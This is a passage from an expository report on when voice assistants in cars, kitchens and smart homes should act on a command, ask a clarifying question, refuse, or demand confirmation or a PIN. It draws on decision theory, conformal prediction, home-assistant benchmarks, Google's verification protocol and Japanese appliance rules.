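Those who would rather have the assistant ask or confirm first can also cite the theory of grounding. People need more or less evidence of understanding depending on their purpose, and they demand more when a mistake would matter. Clark and Brennan also note that two partners can hold different standards. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking long after the child is satisfied. A car's assistant may likewise need stronger evidence than a relaxed driver thinks necessary.

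They can also point out that people handle wrong feedback badly. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 120 telephone calls by 20 people to two Dutch train timetable systems. One system mostly checked its understanding indirectly, by including it in the next question. When a caller asked to go to Reuver, for example, it replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The other asked callers directly whether it had understood. When the system was wrong, callers used an average of 7.12 words to reply to the indirect checks and 3.44 to the direct ones. They said nothing in response to 10.3% of these indirect checks and 2.6% of these direct ones, although each figure represents only three silences.

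Some of that difficulty came from having to correct one thing while answering another. A statement such as "Turning off the reading lights" needs no answer, so it should be easier to correct. But Nuance warns that users may miss a mistake in such feedback or feel reluctant to correct it. The system may also misrecognise the correction. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 finding by Levow that the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correctly recognised utterance and 44% after a misrecognised one, probably because people over-pronounce when they repeat themselves. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but a command to undo an action still tends to come from an annoyed or frightened person, just after the system has made a mistake.

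Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with feedback and switching to direct questions at the first sign of trouble. This suits a playlist or a cabin fan, where a first mistake does little harm and the assistant can adjust afterwards. But a first mistake with the headlights on an unlit road may cause a crash before the assistant can switch to questions.

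## The case for asking when the meaning is uncertain

A question can prevent that first mistake. If the assistant asks "Cabin lights or headlights?" before it switches anything off, the road stays lit while the driver answers. The assistant should ask only when a wrong guess would, on average, be worse for the user than having to answer. Decision theory offers a way to compare the two.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The paper lists twelve principles for such programs. One is to use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the downside of "bothering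 a user needlessly". Another is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain.

Horvitz scored each possible outcome from 0 to 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is p × (the value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (the value of acting when the user does not). The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. An unnecessary question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action wastes a little time. The best choice therefore tends to be doing nothing when p is low, asking when p is middling and acting when p is high.

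### When a question is worth its cost

Someone who gives a car a spoken command wants something, so the doubt is about what. Horvitz's reasoning then needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the likeliest meaning is the right one
- H, the harm of a wrong action
- q, the cost of a question to the user
- e, the chance that the question fails to catch the error
- r, the cost of refusing

The average loss from acting is (1 − p)H, because harm follows only if the guess is wrong. The average loss from asking is q + e(1 − p)H, because the question always burdens the user, and the harm still follows if the guess was wrong and the question didn't reveal it. The loss from refusing is r.

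An example with invented numbers compares acting, asking and refusing. Suppose a refusal causes 1 unit of annoyance, a question causes 0.5, and acting on the wrong meaning causes H units of harm. The assistant is 95% sure of the meaning, and asking fails to catch 2% of errors. The expected total of annoyance and harm is then 0.05H for acting, 0.5 + 0.001H for asking, and 1 for refusing. Acting is best when H is below about 10, asking when it is between about 10 and 500, and refusing when it is above 500.

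| Harm of a wrong action (invented) | Acting | Asking | Refusing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, such as the wrong song | 0.1 | 0.502 | 1 | Act |
| 100, such as a ruined dinner | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | Ask |
| 10,000, such as losing the headlights on an unlit road | 500 | 10.5 | 1 | Refuse |

The assistant's confidence in the meaning is the same in all three rows, but each command needs a different response. If a designer sets one confidence threshold for every command, the assistant will therefore ask either too many questions about music commands or too few about oven commands.

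In general, acting is better than asking when the harm H is less than q / ((1 − e)(1 − p)), and asking is better than refusing when H is less than (r − q) / (e(1 − p)). Greater uncertainty lowers both limits. If the assistant is only 60% sure, it should start asking at a harm of about 1.3 and refusing at about 63. So the assistant should sometimes refuse a very unclear command rather than ask about it.

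A question is worth asking at some level of harm only if q is less than r(1 − e), a condition that does not depend on the probability p. So if a question bothers the user almost as much as a refusal would, the assistant should never ask, however unsure it is. This may be the case for a driver in heavy traffic.

The share of errors that questions miss, e, is easy to underestimate because a driver may say "yes" without listening, or the recogniser may mishear the answer. If e is 20% instead of 2%, asking is the best option only when the harm is between about 13 and 50, a much narrower range than before.

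The calculation also assumes that every wrong guess does the same harm. Suppose the assistant on a dark road estimates a 70% chance that the driver wants the headlights off and a 30% chance that they mean the cabin lights. Switching off the cabin lights is probably not what the driver asked for, but the mistake would do almost no harm. Switching them off and telling the driver may be better than asking or acting on the more likely meaning. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

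Finally, H covers only the harm that comes from a misunderstanding. If the driver really does want the headlights off on a motorway, p is close to 1 and the formula favours acting, so a clarification question doesn't protect against a command that is clear but dangerous.

### Where the numbers come from

A machine has a finite list of functions, so engineers can estimate H in advance by rating how bad it would be to trigger each function by mistake in each machine state. The language model then never has to estimate H itself.

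Horvitz points out that designers who find such scores artificial can set the probability thresholds directly. Any choice of thresholds still implies some view of how bad each outcome is. With the invented scores above and a harm of 100, the assistant should act only if it is more than 99.5% sure, ask if it is between 75% and 99.5% sure, and refuse otherwise. LookOut let its users change the thresholds. That would suit a music player, where the user is the one affected by a wrong guess, but not headlights, which also protect other people on the road.

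The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also depends on the situation. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. Failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the program should act more readily. A driver joining a motorway may be both concentrating and in a hurry, and a designer would have to decide which effect is stronger.

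The probability p is harder to estimate. LookOut took it from a classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. A program can prompt a language model for a confidence figure or read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, but either figure can be too high. Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 40, and the confidence figure is 99% when the model is right only 90% of the time. Using the 99% figure, the expected penalty is 0.4 for acting and about 0.51 for asking, so the assistant acts. The true expected penalty for acting is 4, roughly seven times that for asking.

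*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) described language models of that time as prone to confident mistakes. Given lettered options, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured D and E over A and B. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may estimate their confidence more accurately, but a manufacturer still has to measure that accuracy for its own model and commands.

A language model that reads only the transcript may assign a high probability to a misheard number, because even an otherwise accurate probability can leave out speech recognition errors. Models that take in audio directly can also get values wrong. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, converted two written tests of tool calling into synthetic speech and gave them to seven such models. On one test, scores were 1.8 to 4.8 points lower than on the written version. When a model succeeded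 with text but failed with speech, it often made broadly the right call but got a value wrong. An oven assistant may therefore get "preheat" right and the temperature wrong, so it needs a separate probability for the temperature.

### Keeping every plausible meaning

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even when a model's stated confidence, such as 90%, is unreliable. Engineers check how much confidence the model gave the right answer in past cases, then keep every answer that reaches a similar level in a new case. Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo.

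In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the program reads the probability of each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. The program removes the options whose probability falls below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

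The threshold comes from calibration examples for which people have recorded the right answer. Suppose a carmaker has 99 recorded commands and wants to keep the right meaning at least 90% of the time. For each command, it notes the confidence that the model gave to the right meaning, then ranks the commands from highest to lowest. The confidence in 90th place, say 0.2, becomes the threshold. When a new driver says "turn off the lights", the model gives 0.7 to the cabin lights, 0.25 to the headlights and 0.05 to the fog lights. The first two are above the threshold, so the car asks whether the driver means the cabin lights or the headlights.

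The guarantee holds if the new command comes from the same source as the 99 examples, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, where the right meaning passes the threshold. This is true even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate, but with poor scores the assistant keeps more options and asks more often.

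Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold slightly stricter so that they could be 99% sure the guarantee held for the examples they had collected. In one set of kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 62% of the time without help. With KnowNo, it did so 87% of the time but asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their combined confidence passed a limit, needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. In a version of this test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 also reached 87% but asked for help 86% of the time. Ren and colleagues built ambiguity into these tests, so a kitchen robot in ordinary use should ask less often.

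The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The new commands must resemble the calibration examples, so a carmaker that calibrates on careful test drivers can't rely on the result for tired parents with children shouting in the back. The person must answer truthfully and correctly. The model's input text must describe the surroundings accurately. If a sensor fails to report that it is dark, the car may wrongly rule out an option and never ask about it. The machine must also be able to carry out the chosen action.

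Even when all of these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to commands on average. If 1% of commands concern the headlights, a car could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95% target. A carmaker could calibrate dangerous functions separately, but that would take many examples. With 400 examples, the highest possible guarantee is about 99.75%, and reaching 99.9% takes at least 999. For rare and very harmful mistakes, blocking the action is more practical than collecting thousands of recordings of near misses.

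Later work builds on the same ideas. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses KnowNo's procedure for multi-step tasks, which scores a whole task by the model's worst step, and also trains the language model further. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) applies conformal methods to exchanges in which a model gathers information as it goes. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) covers training models to decide when and how to ask.

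### What to ask

Once a threshold shows that several meanings remain, the assistant has to choose a question. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing one that narrows down the possibilities. The model writes a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions, then works out how each question would divide the solutions. It asks the question with the greatest expected information gain after subtracting a penalty for asking. If all the solutions are equally likely, the best question with a given number of answers divides them into groups of equal size.

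If a car has eight lamps, four inside and four outside, identifying the one the driver means takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no questions that each halve the options. "Inside or outside?" always leaves four lamps and gains one bit. "Do you mean the reading light?" leaves seven lamps most of the time and gains only about half a bit on average. Reading out all eight names would gain the full three bits, but the driver would have to listen to the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few answers for this reason.

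The assumption that all meanings are equally likely suits a program with no information about the user. An assistant in a car or kitchen often has more information, and some distinctions matter more than others. Asking which of two reading lights to switch off gains one bit of information but prevents almost no harm. Asking "Inside or outside?" gains the same amount and also separates the lamps that are safe to switch off from those that are not. The assistant should therefore weigh a question by the harm it could prevent as well as by the number of meanings it rules out.

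Kobalczyk and colleagues also distinguish an ambiguous request from an uncertain model. A model can be unsure about a clear command because the task is too hard. The user can't fix that by explaining the command again, so the assistant should say it cannot do the task reliably.

Before asking a question, the assistant should check whether it can resolve the ambiguity itself, as CAR-bench requires. It should also rule out any meaning it could not act on safely, which makes the car safer and can make the question unnecessary. For example, if a driver on a dark motorway asks for the lights to be turned off, the assistant should not offer the headlights as a choice. The cabin lights may then be the only meaning left, and the assistant can switch them off and say so.

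Stored preferences can further reduce the number of questions an assistant needs to ask. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a home assistant that remembers which devices a user approved for requests such as "movie night". When the user makes a similar request, the assistant takes a weighted average of the earlier choices. It weights each choice by the cube of the similarity between the old and new requests, multiplied by a factor that halves about every seven days. For example, if a user switched a lamp on for film nights two, three and four days ago but left it off yesterday, and the requests were all equally similar, the formula would give a 71% chance that the user wants the lamp on tonight, despite yesterday's exception.

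In a simulation with 30 series of eight requests, AdaHome repeated a settled preference 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method that added past requests to the model's prompt. After a temporary change, AdaHome returned to the old habit in 80% of cases and the other method did so in 10%. AdaHome's memory stores only whether each device was on or off, so it cannot learn an oven temperature. Its formula also leaves out the machine's state, so a car that had learned to switch everything off for a driver who naps in car parks would need another check before doing so on the road.

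If a question is still necessary, the assistant should ask for the one missing fact. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants in simulated homes, sets out criteria for such questions. A good question has a clear focus, fits what the user has already said, and asks about something the command left open, such as the device, the action, its extent or its timing. A question fails if the command was already clear, or if it asks for information the assistant has, introduces new assumptions, or is as general as "What do you want to do?"

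The test's instructions include a model answer for a user who says the living room is a little hot. The assistant mentions that the room has a fan and an air conditioner, then asks which to adjust. Because the question names two real devices, the user can answer in one or two words. In a car, the assistant could ask a shorter question, such as "Cabin lights or headlights?" Naming both options also guards against automatic agreement, because "yes" does not answer the question. Two options may not be enough if the missing fact is a number. In SMH-Bench, the command "Use the oven to heat up my lunch" lacks a duration, and the oven starts once the user says five minutes.

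The assistant also needs a rule for when nobody answers. LookOut based its waiting time on how likely the user was to want help, waited longer if it heard "hmm" or "uh", and withdrew its offer if no answer came. The same rule suits ovens and cars when a wrong guess could do harm. If the driver says nothing after "Cabin lights or headlights?", the assistant should leave both as they are.

### Tests of assistants that ask

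*SMH-Bench* tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks, 150 of them ambiguous, in two setups. In one, the model received a full description of the home and gave a single answer. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices and looked up details as needed. On the ambiguous tasks, 12 of the 13 models did better when they looked up details. The exception was MiniMax-M2.7, which fell from 60.7% to 52.0%.

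The table gives results for four of the models. The last two columns show the number of errors of two kinds that the models made across all tasks when they answered from the full description.

| Model | Ambiguous tasks, full description | Ambiguous tasks, looking up devices | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 33 | 32 |
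| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 85 | 26 |

The models that answered at once already had the details of every device, so extra information cannot explain the improvement. Looking up a few relevant devices may have helped models concentrate on the facts that mattered. The two set-ups also required different answer formats, which may account for part of the difference.

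The error counts show that models of similar overall ability can tend toward opposite errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely asked needlessly but skipped 46 necessary questions, while GPT-5.4 asked 60 needless questions and skipped 25 necessary ones. At the invented penalty of 0.5 per question, GPT-5.4's extra questions add 23 units, but it skipped 21 fewer necessary questions. Its total penalty is therefore lower if the average penalty for skipping a necessary question is above about 1.1. By that measure, GPT-5.4's pattern is better suited to an oven and Claude's to a playlist. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently, so a manufacturer would need to count both errors again for the model it installs.

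Most models did worse on ambiguous tasks in larger homes. When it could look up devices, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 98.7% in the simplest homes and 63.3% in the most complex one, which had 135 devices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.3% in both. The complex home had only 30 ambiguous tasks, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 35-point drop is too large for that. A modern car has at least as many functions that an assistant could confuse.

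An assistant can also score lower on a test for being careful. Lim and colleagues compared AdaHome with their own versions of three other home assistants on 90 commands. Thirty commands named the device and action, 30 implied them, as in "The room is too hot", and 30 depended on taste, as in "I want to relax". All four assistants used the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on a computer worth about £200 to £300.

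| Assistant | Commands that named the device | Commands that depended on taste | Switched on extra devices after a clear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHome | 86.7% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmony | 41.1% | 92.2% | 37.8% |
| SAGE | 63.3% | 84.4% | 2.2% |
| Sasha | 56.7% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Sasha scored only 30.0% on commands about matters of taste, largely because it does nothing when it can't determine what the user wants. Lim and colleagues had switched off user feedback for every system, so no assistant could get an answer to a question. A larger language model judged whether each action was reasonable, so an assistant that guessed something plausible succeeded and one that did nothing failed. That is fair enough for "I want to relax", since dimming the wrong lamp does little harm. But Harmony, which scored highest on matters of taste, also switched on extra devices after more than a third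 of the clear commands. If one of those devices were an oven, Sasha's caution would look much better.

AdaHome is designed to show its plan for an ambiguous command and let the user approve or correct it. It relies on a classifier to identify ambiguous commands, but the classifier sorted only 75.6% of the 90 commands correctly. Lim and colleagues conclude that these mistakes affect speed more than accuracy, but they measured this without the approval step. With that step switched on, AdaHome could carry out a misclassified ambiguous command without the user's approval. AdaHome is also slow. It took an average of 10 to 15 seconds per command on the test computer, and asking the user a question would add to that.

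### When people disagree about the right question

All of these scores depend on someone deciding when an assistant should have asked, and people often disagree about that. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a project between the university KAIST and BMW, tested Korean-language assistants for cars. Three people read each sample conversation and judged whether the assistant had clarified an unclear request properly. They disagreed on 32 of 65 samples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was the lowest figure for any of the dialogue skills, compared with 0.82 for responses to harmful requests.

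Jeong and colleagues then compared a panel of three language models with the majority view of the human judges. When the panel accepted a clarification, the majority agreed 73% of the time, but the panel accepted only half of the clarifications that the majority had accepted. In one case, a driver complained about traffic and asked about public transport. The assistant described a bus and a train route, then asked which the driver preferred. Most of the judges accepted this, but the panel rejected it because the assistant had listed the options before asking a question to narrow them down.

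The samples were written conversations about navigation and car manuals, so agreement could be higher for commands such as "turn off the lights". SMH-Bench reports that judgments by GPT-5 matched people's in 98% of 200 sampled cases. But GPT-5 also graded factual answers, such as how many lights are on, which are much easier to agree about. The written criteria may also have raised agreement.

A developer who trains an assistant on such judgements partly trains it to share the judges' taste. For low-stakes commands, it would make more sense to let each user decide how often the assistant asks, as LookOut did. For dangerous commands, developers can avoid most of the disagreement over taste by testing what the machine did. Whether a car kept its headlights on in the dark matters much more than whether three people liked the wording of its question.

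### Questions the assistant does not know to ask

An assistant that needs a temperature to start the oven can ask for one, but nothing prompts it to ask about a safety rule it hasn't been told. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that carry out computer tasks. It made the goal, background information or restrictions vague or absent in 48 tasks, then tested five models in four software set-ups. When the restrictions were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

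Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions, by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same task under full instructions. They estimated that with answers, the agents would have finished much of the work they had left undone, but most violations of restrictions would still have occurred. The estimate assumes that every answer supplied all the missing information, and computer tasks differ from cooking, but a similar problem could arise in a kitchen. An oven assistant might ask for the temperature and time, get correct answers, and then heat an oven with a plastic tray inside. Asking a better question about the temperature wouldn't prevent this, but requiring a camera check of the oven before any remote preheat might.

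## The case for confirming risky commands and checking who is speaking

When a driver in a car park says "unlock all the doors", the command is clear, but the assistant may still be right to check before acting. The recogniser may have transcribed "lock" as "unlock", the driver may have said the wrong word, or the voice may belong to a child in the back. Confirmation lets a person approve or cancel the action the assistant has selected.

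The main advantage of a confirmation over a clarification question is that it doesn't depend on the assistant being unsure. If Lynk & Co had required confirmation for every change to the headlights, the Z20 would have asked for it regardless of its software's confidence. A manufacturer can write such a rule with only a list of risky functions, without reliable probabilities. A confirmation can catch misheard words and slips of the tongue, and if it requires a code, it can also stop most people who aren't authorized to give the command. If only a few commands need confirmation, it takes the user a few seconds a day.

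### Google's challenge, step by step

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect home devices to Google's assistant, turns this idea into a protocol. It has two kinds of challenge, a yes-or-no question and a PIN. "Unlock the door" goes through four steps:

1. **Request.** The assistant interprets the sentence and sends an unlock command to the lock manufacturer's server.
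2. **Challenge.** The server leaves the lock alone and returns an error saying that it needs a PIN. The assistant asks, "Can I have your security code?"
3. **Reply.** The person says the digits, and the assistant sends the same command again with the digits attached.
4. **Execution.** The server checks the digits, unlocks the door and reports the lock's new state.

After a wrong code, the assistant asks again. The server can block further attempts, and the assistant then sends the person to the device's app. A stranger who makes three different guesses at a four-digit code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right.

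The manufacturer's server makes the final decision, so an assistant that misinterprets a sentence can't unlock the door without the code. A yes-or-no challenge gives weaker protection because the second message contains only a field set to "true". The server cannot distinguish the owner's "yes" from one spoken on a television or from another word that the assistant misheard as "yes".

Google makes a challenge compulsory for these functions, and a product that lacks it cannot be certified:

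| Function | Required check |
|---|---|
| Turning a camera on or off | PIN |
| Opening or closing a door, garage door, gate or window | PIN |
| Unlocking a lock | PIN |
| Disarming an alarm, or cancelling a disarm | PIN |
| Restarting, updating or controlling a router | PIN |
| Setting the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan | Yes or no |

Most of this list protects against intruders. It has no entry for ovens, although a manufacturer may add a challenge to any device. For locks, Google requires the code only to unlock and suggests a simple yes for locking. For windows, it requires the code for both opening and closing, even when a person just wants to keep out the rain. The code does not prevent a closing window from trapping a hand.

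As described earlier, Apple and Amazon instead advise developers to sort actions by how serious a mistake would be. That approach can cover an oven as well as a lock, but each developer has to decide what counts as serious.

A manufacturer can also make the challenge depend on circumstances. In one of Google's examples, a door requires verification only when the owner's key fob is not nearby. A car could likewise skip the challenge when its own key is nearby.

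Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations*, a tutorial for the same developers, adds a yes-or-no challenge to a washing machine. Its sample code requires a yes before switching the washer on or off. Manufacturers should not copy the requirement for switching off, because someone whose machine is flooding the floor would have to answer a question first. The tutorial handles an open lid better, by having the server return an error and the assistant tell the user to close the lid and try again. A yes from the user would not make it safe to run the machine with the lid open. The server should check the lid again when a yes arrives, since someone may have opened it during the exchange.

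### Why Japan has a rule for air conditioners

Google gives no reason for the Japanese rule. The likeliest explanation is Japan's law on electrical appliances, though the fit is imperfect.

Japan has long restricted which appliances people may switch on from a distance. Its exemption for voice-operated appliances covers only lamps, audio equipment and similar indoor devices of up to 300 watts, less than a typical air conditioner uses. In May 2013 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) amended the technical standards. Its notice, *電気用品の技術上の基準を定める省令の解釈の一部改正について* (2013), also allowed remote switching over a communication line if the appliance met nine conditions.

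The current version is METI's *通信回線を利用した遠隔操作に対する要求事項* ("Requirements for remote operation over communication lines", 2026). Among other things, it requires the appliance to have appropriate safeguards against mistaken operation. The manufacturer must also either give the operator feedback on the result or combine operation tests with warnings in the manual. Controls on the appliance must take priority over remote commands, and people nearby must be able to disconnect it easily. A question that names the new temperature would be a sensible safeguard against mistakes, but METI does not require one.

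Air conditioners can also do serious harm without causing a fire or an electric shock. METI's *Guidelines for ensuring safety with the IoT connection* (2021) mention control through smart speakers and list heat stroke among the harms that remote operation could cause. An air conditioner that heats a room in August instead of cooling it would endanger a baby or a bedridden patient who cannot reach the controls. METI suggests functions that warn people near the appliance and ask both them and the remote operator to take action. For a bedridden patient, confirmation from someone at the bedside would be more useful than confirmation from a relative at work.

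The law only partly explains Google's rule. *令和元年度産業保安等技術基準策定研究開発等事業* (2020), a study by NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting for the ministry, explains that the remote-operation requirements concern switching on an appliance from a place where the operator can't see it. Google applies its challenge to the temperature function, not to the on-off switch. Changing the mode to "heat" may start an idle air conditioner, which would explain part of the mismatch. But METI's conditions also apply to many other appliances, and Google singles out the air conditioner.

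Air-conditioner manufacturers include confirmation and checks in their instructions to customers. Fujitsu General (2024) tells owners that a Google speaker may ask whether to carry out an operation and that they should answer yes or no. Mitsubishi Electric tells customers to check on the people in the room, speak only from a place in the home where they can see the air conditioner, listen to the announced result, and then look at what the machine is doing. A person who follows those instructions is not operating the appliance remotely in METI's sense, because they can see it, but they lose much of the convenience of a voice command.

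### What a readback should name

A readback is a confirmation that repeats the action the assistant is about to take, such as "Unlock the back door?" It lets the speaker catch a misheard command. If the assistant only asks "Are you sure?", someone who said "lock the back door" can honestly answer yes, and an assistant that heard "unlock" will then unlock it.

Google's examples show that a readback can omit details of the command. When a user asks the assistant to dim the living room light, it replies, "Dimming the living room light. Are you sure?" The prepared command sets the brightness to 12, but the user didn't choose that number and doesn't hear it. The first sentence of the reply also sounds as though the light is already dimming. In a better example, the user asks only for heat, and the assistant asks whether to "set the heat on the air conditioner to 28 degrees". The server took the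 28 from the air conditioner's settings, so the question tells the user something that might change the answer.

Google's request for a PIN checks that the speaker knows a secret, but it doesn't reveal a misheard command. In Google's examples, the assistant asks "Can I have your security code?" both before unlocking a door and before dimming a light. Saying "To unlock the back door, say your code" would take about a second longer and guard against both misheard commands and unauthorized speakers.

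A readback can also be out of date. Mitsubishi Electric warns that when someone changes the mode or temperature with the air conditioner's own remote control, the change can take up to five minutes to reach the smart speaker's controls. During that time, an assistant might read back the old temperature. It should fetch the current setting before asking for confirmation, or say that the setting is unavailable.

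A confirmation question that names the action may still not be enough if the danger lies in the action's consequences. NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting describes two fires in Tokyo that began after a robot vacuum cleaner pushed an electric heater. In December 2018 a heater standing 50 centimetres from a sofa ended up touching it while the resident was downstairs. In February 2019 a robot on a timer pushed a heater under a desk while the resident was out, and the fire burned 20 square metres. Neither account mentions a voice command, but both residents would probably have said yes to "Start the vacuum cleaner?" Asking whether the heater was switched off might have prevented the fires, but a designer would have had to anticipate the hazard to include that question.

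For an oven, a useful readback would be "Heat the oven to 220 degrees Celsius with nobody in the kitchen?" It gives the number, the unit and the fact that makes the command risky. The oven needs a sensor to detect that the kitchen is empty, but without one it could ask whether anybody is there.

The likely results for a smart lock or an oven depend on the wording of the question and the kind of mistake:

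| What has gone wrong | "Are you sure?" | A question that names the action | "Can I have your security code?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser heard "unlock" instead of "lock" | Usually missed | Caught if the person listens | Caught only if the request seems odd |
| The person said "unlock" but meant "lock" | Caught if the person notices the slip | Caught if the person listens | Caught only if the request seems odd |
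| A child gave the command | Missed | Missed | Caught unless the child knows the code |
| A television gave the command | Usually caught, because nobody answers | Usually caught, because nobody answers | Caught |
| The owner doesn't know about a danger | Missed | Missed unless the question mentions it | Missed |

### Reading back an order at a kiosk

At a restaurant kiosk, the customer can read the order on a screen while speaking, so a readback adds little time. A drive-through without a screen has to read the order aloud, and at about 150 words a minute, a 40-word order takes 16 seconds. That would use up most of the 21 seconds that automated lanes saved in Intouch Insight's comparison. A spoken readback should therefore focus on the parts of the order that are most likely to be wrong or where an error would matter most.

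The assistant should confirm quantities first, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and a mix-up changes both the bill and the kitchen's work. It can say "fifteen, one-five" or give the total, since a customer who expected to pay for 15 coffees will notice the price of 50. It should also repeat changes to the standard recipe, such as "no cheese". If the customer changes one item, the assistant needs to read back only that item and the new total.

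Repeating an order back is not enough when a customer has a food allergy. A customer who says "no peanuts" may dislike them or may be at risk of a fatal reaction, and the assistant should ask which. If it is an allergy, a yes to "No peanuts, is that right?" confirms only that the kiosk heard the request correctly. There could still be peanuts in the sauce, in the fryer or on the worker's gloves. The kiosk should show the restaurant's allergen information, pass the order to an employee and not promise that the meal is safe. A label on the finished order lets the customer check again before eating.

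Tapping a card to pay is already a physical confirmation, but it protects the customer only if the screen shows the items and the final amount before the tap. If a kiosk charges a stored card after a spoken "yes", a friend in the queue could approve the charge, so the kiosk should ask for a tap or a code. Kiosks should also use separate questions to offer extra items and to confirm the order, because a "yes" to "Anything else, or is that everything?" could mean either.

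### What a spoken yes cannot prove

To make conversation easier, many assistants accept a reply to their own question without another wake word. While waiting for that reply, they can mistake nearby speech for consent, such as a "yes" meant for a passenger, a child or a caller on the phone. Requiring a specific phrase like "yes, unlock" makes this mistake less likely and takes little effort.

Commands from a television are easier to guard against. A character in a film may say "turn on the oven", but the next line is unlikely to answer the assistant's request for confirmation, and the assistant must do nothing if nobody answers. Requiring a spoken yes would also help with the noises that Mitsubishi Electric warns about, such as a pet's cry that the speaker mistakes for a command, because the noise would have to trigger the assistant twice in a row. The company advises customers to place the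 speaker carefully and to switch off its voice recognition if false triggers are likely while they are out.

Someone who has recorded the owner saying "unlock the door", "yes" and the PIN can defeat a confirmation prompt by playing each recording at the right moment. Attackers can also hide commands in sounds that people don't notice or inject them into a microphone by other means. A spoken PIN is particularly exposed because anyone within earshot can learn it the first time the owner uses it. Typing the PIN on a phone avoids this but requires the user's hands and eyes.

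Even when the right person confirms a command, they may be mistaken about the situation. A driver may agree to unlock the doors without having seen the cyclist beside the car. A confirmation shows only that someone agreed to what the assistant said, so the machine still needs sensors to detect what the person cannot see. For an oven, pressing a button on the front panel would also show that someone is standing there, which a voice command cannot do.

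### Recognising the speaker

Speaker recognition tries to identify who is talking without asking for a password or PIN. The user first records a few phrases, and the software uses them to calculate a numerical profile of the voice. It compares each new command with that profile and accepts the speaker if the similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the owner more often, especially if the owner has a cold, whispers, or speaks over road noise. Short commands are harder to compare because they contain little speech.

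Suppose, using invented rates, that a car's voice system accepts the owner 98% of the time and wrongly accepts other speakers 2% of the time. If the owner makes 950 of 1,000 unlock requests and other people make 50, the car rejects 19 of the owner's requests and accepts one from somebody else. But the 2% is an average across speakers, and if the owner has a sister with a similar voice, the car may unlock for her nearly every time.

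Checking the voice again when the person says "yes" adds less protection than it seems to, because if the owner's sister passes the first check, she will probably pass the second. So will a good recording or an artificial copy of the owner's voice. The chance of accepting the wrong person twice would be 0.04% (2% of 2%) only if the two checks failed independently. Combining speaker recognition with a key, a phone or a code adds more protection because these fail for different reasons.

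Accuracy measured with adults in a quiet laboratory may not hold for children in a moving car. Children's voices also change as they grow, so an old voice profile becomes less useful. The manufacturer would have to test the system with siblings, different accents, open windows and recordings played through a phone. It should report separately how often the system rejects the owner and how often it accepts someone else, since a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

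Even with perfect recognition, an assistant needs rules about what each person may do. A passenger should be able to change the temperature at their own seat, and a babysitter should be able to turn off a heater. An assistant that obeyed only the owner would needlessly refuse both. It makes more sense to check identity only for particular functions, such as unlocking, payment and access to messages. In a car, several microphones can help locate the seat a voice came from, which may be enough for the assistant to let a child open the nearest sunblind but not the door.

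A command that makes the machine safer should not require an identity check. After a crash, a child may be the only person able to ask the car to unlock its doors, and requiring the owner's voice or a PIN could be deadly. A smart lock at home poses the same problem during a fire, which is one reason to keep an inside handle that works without the assistant.

### When people say yes without listening

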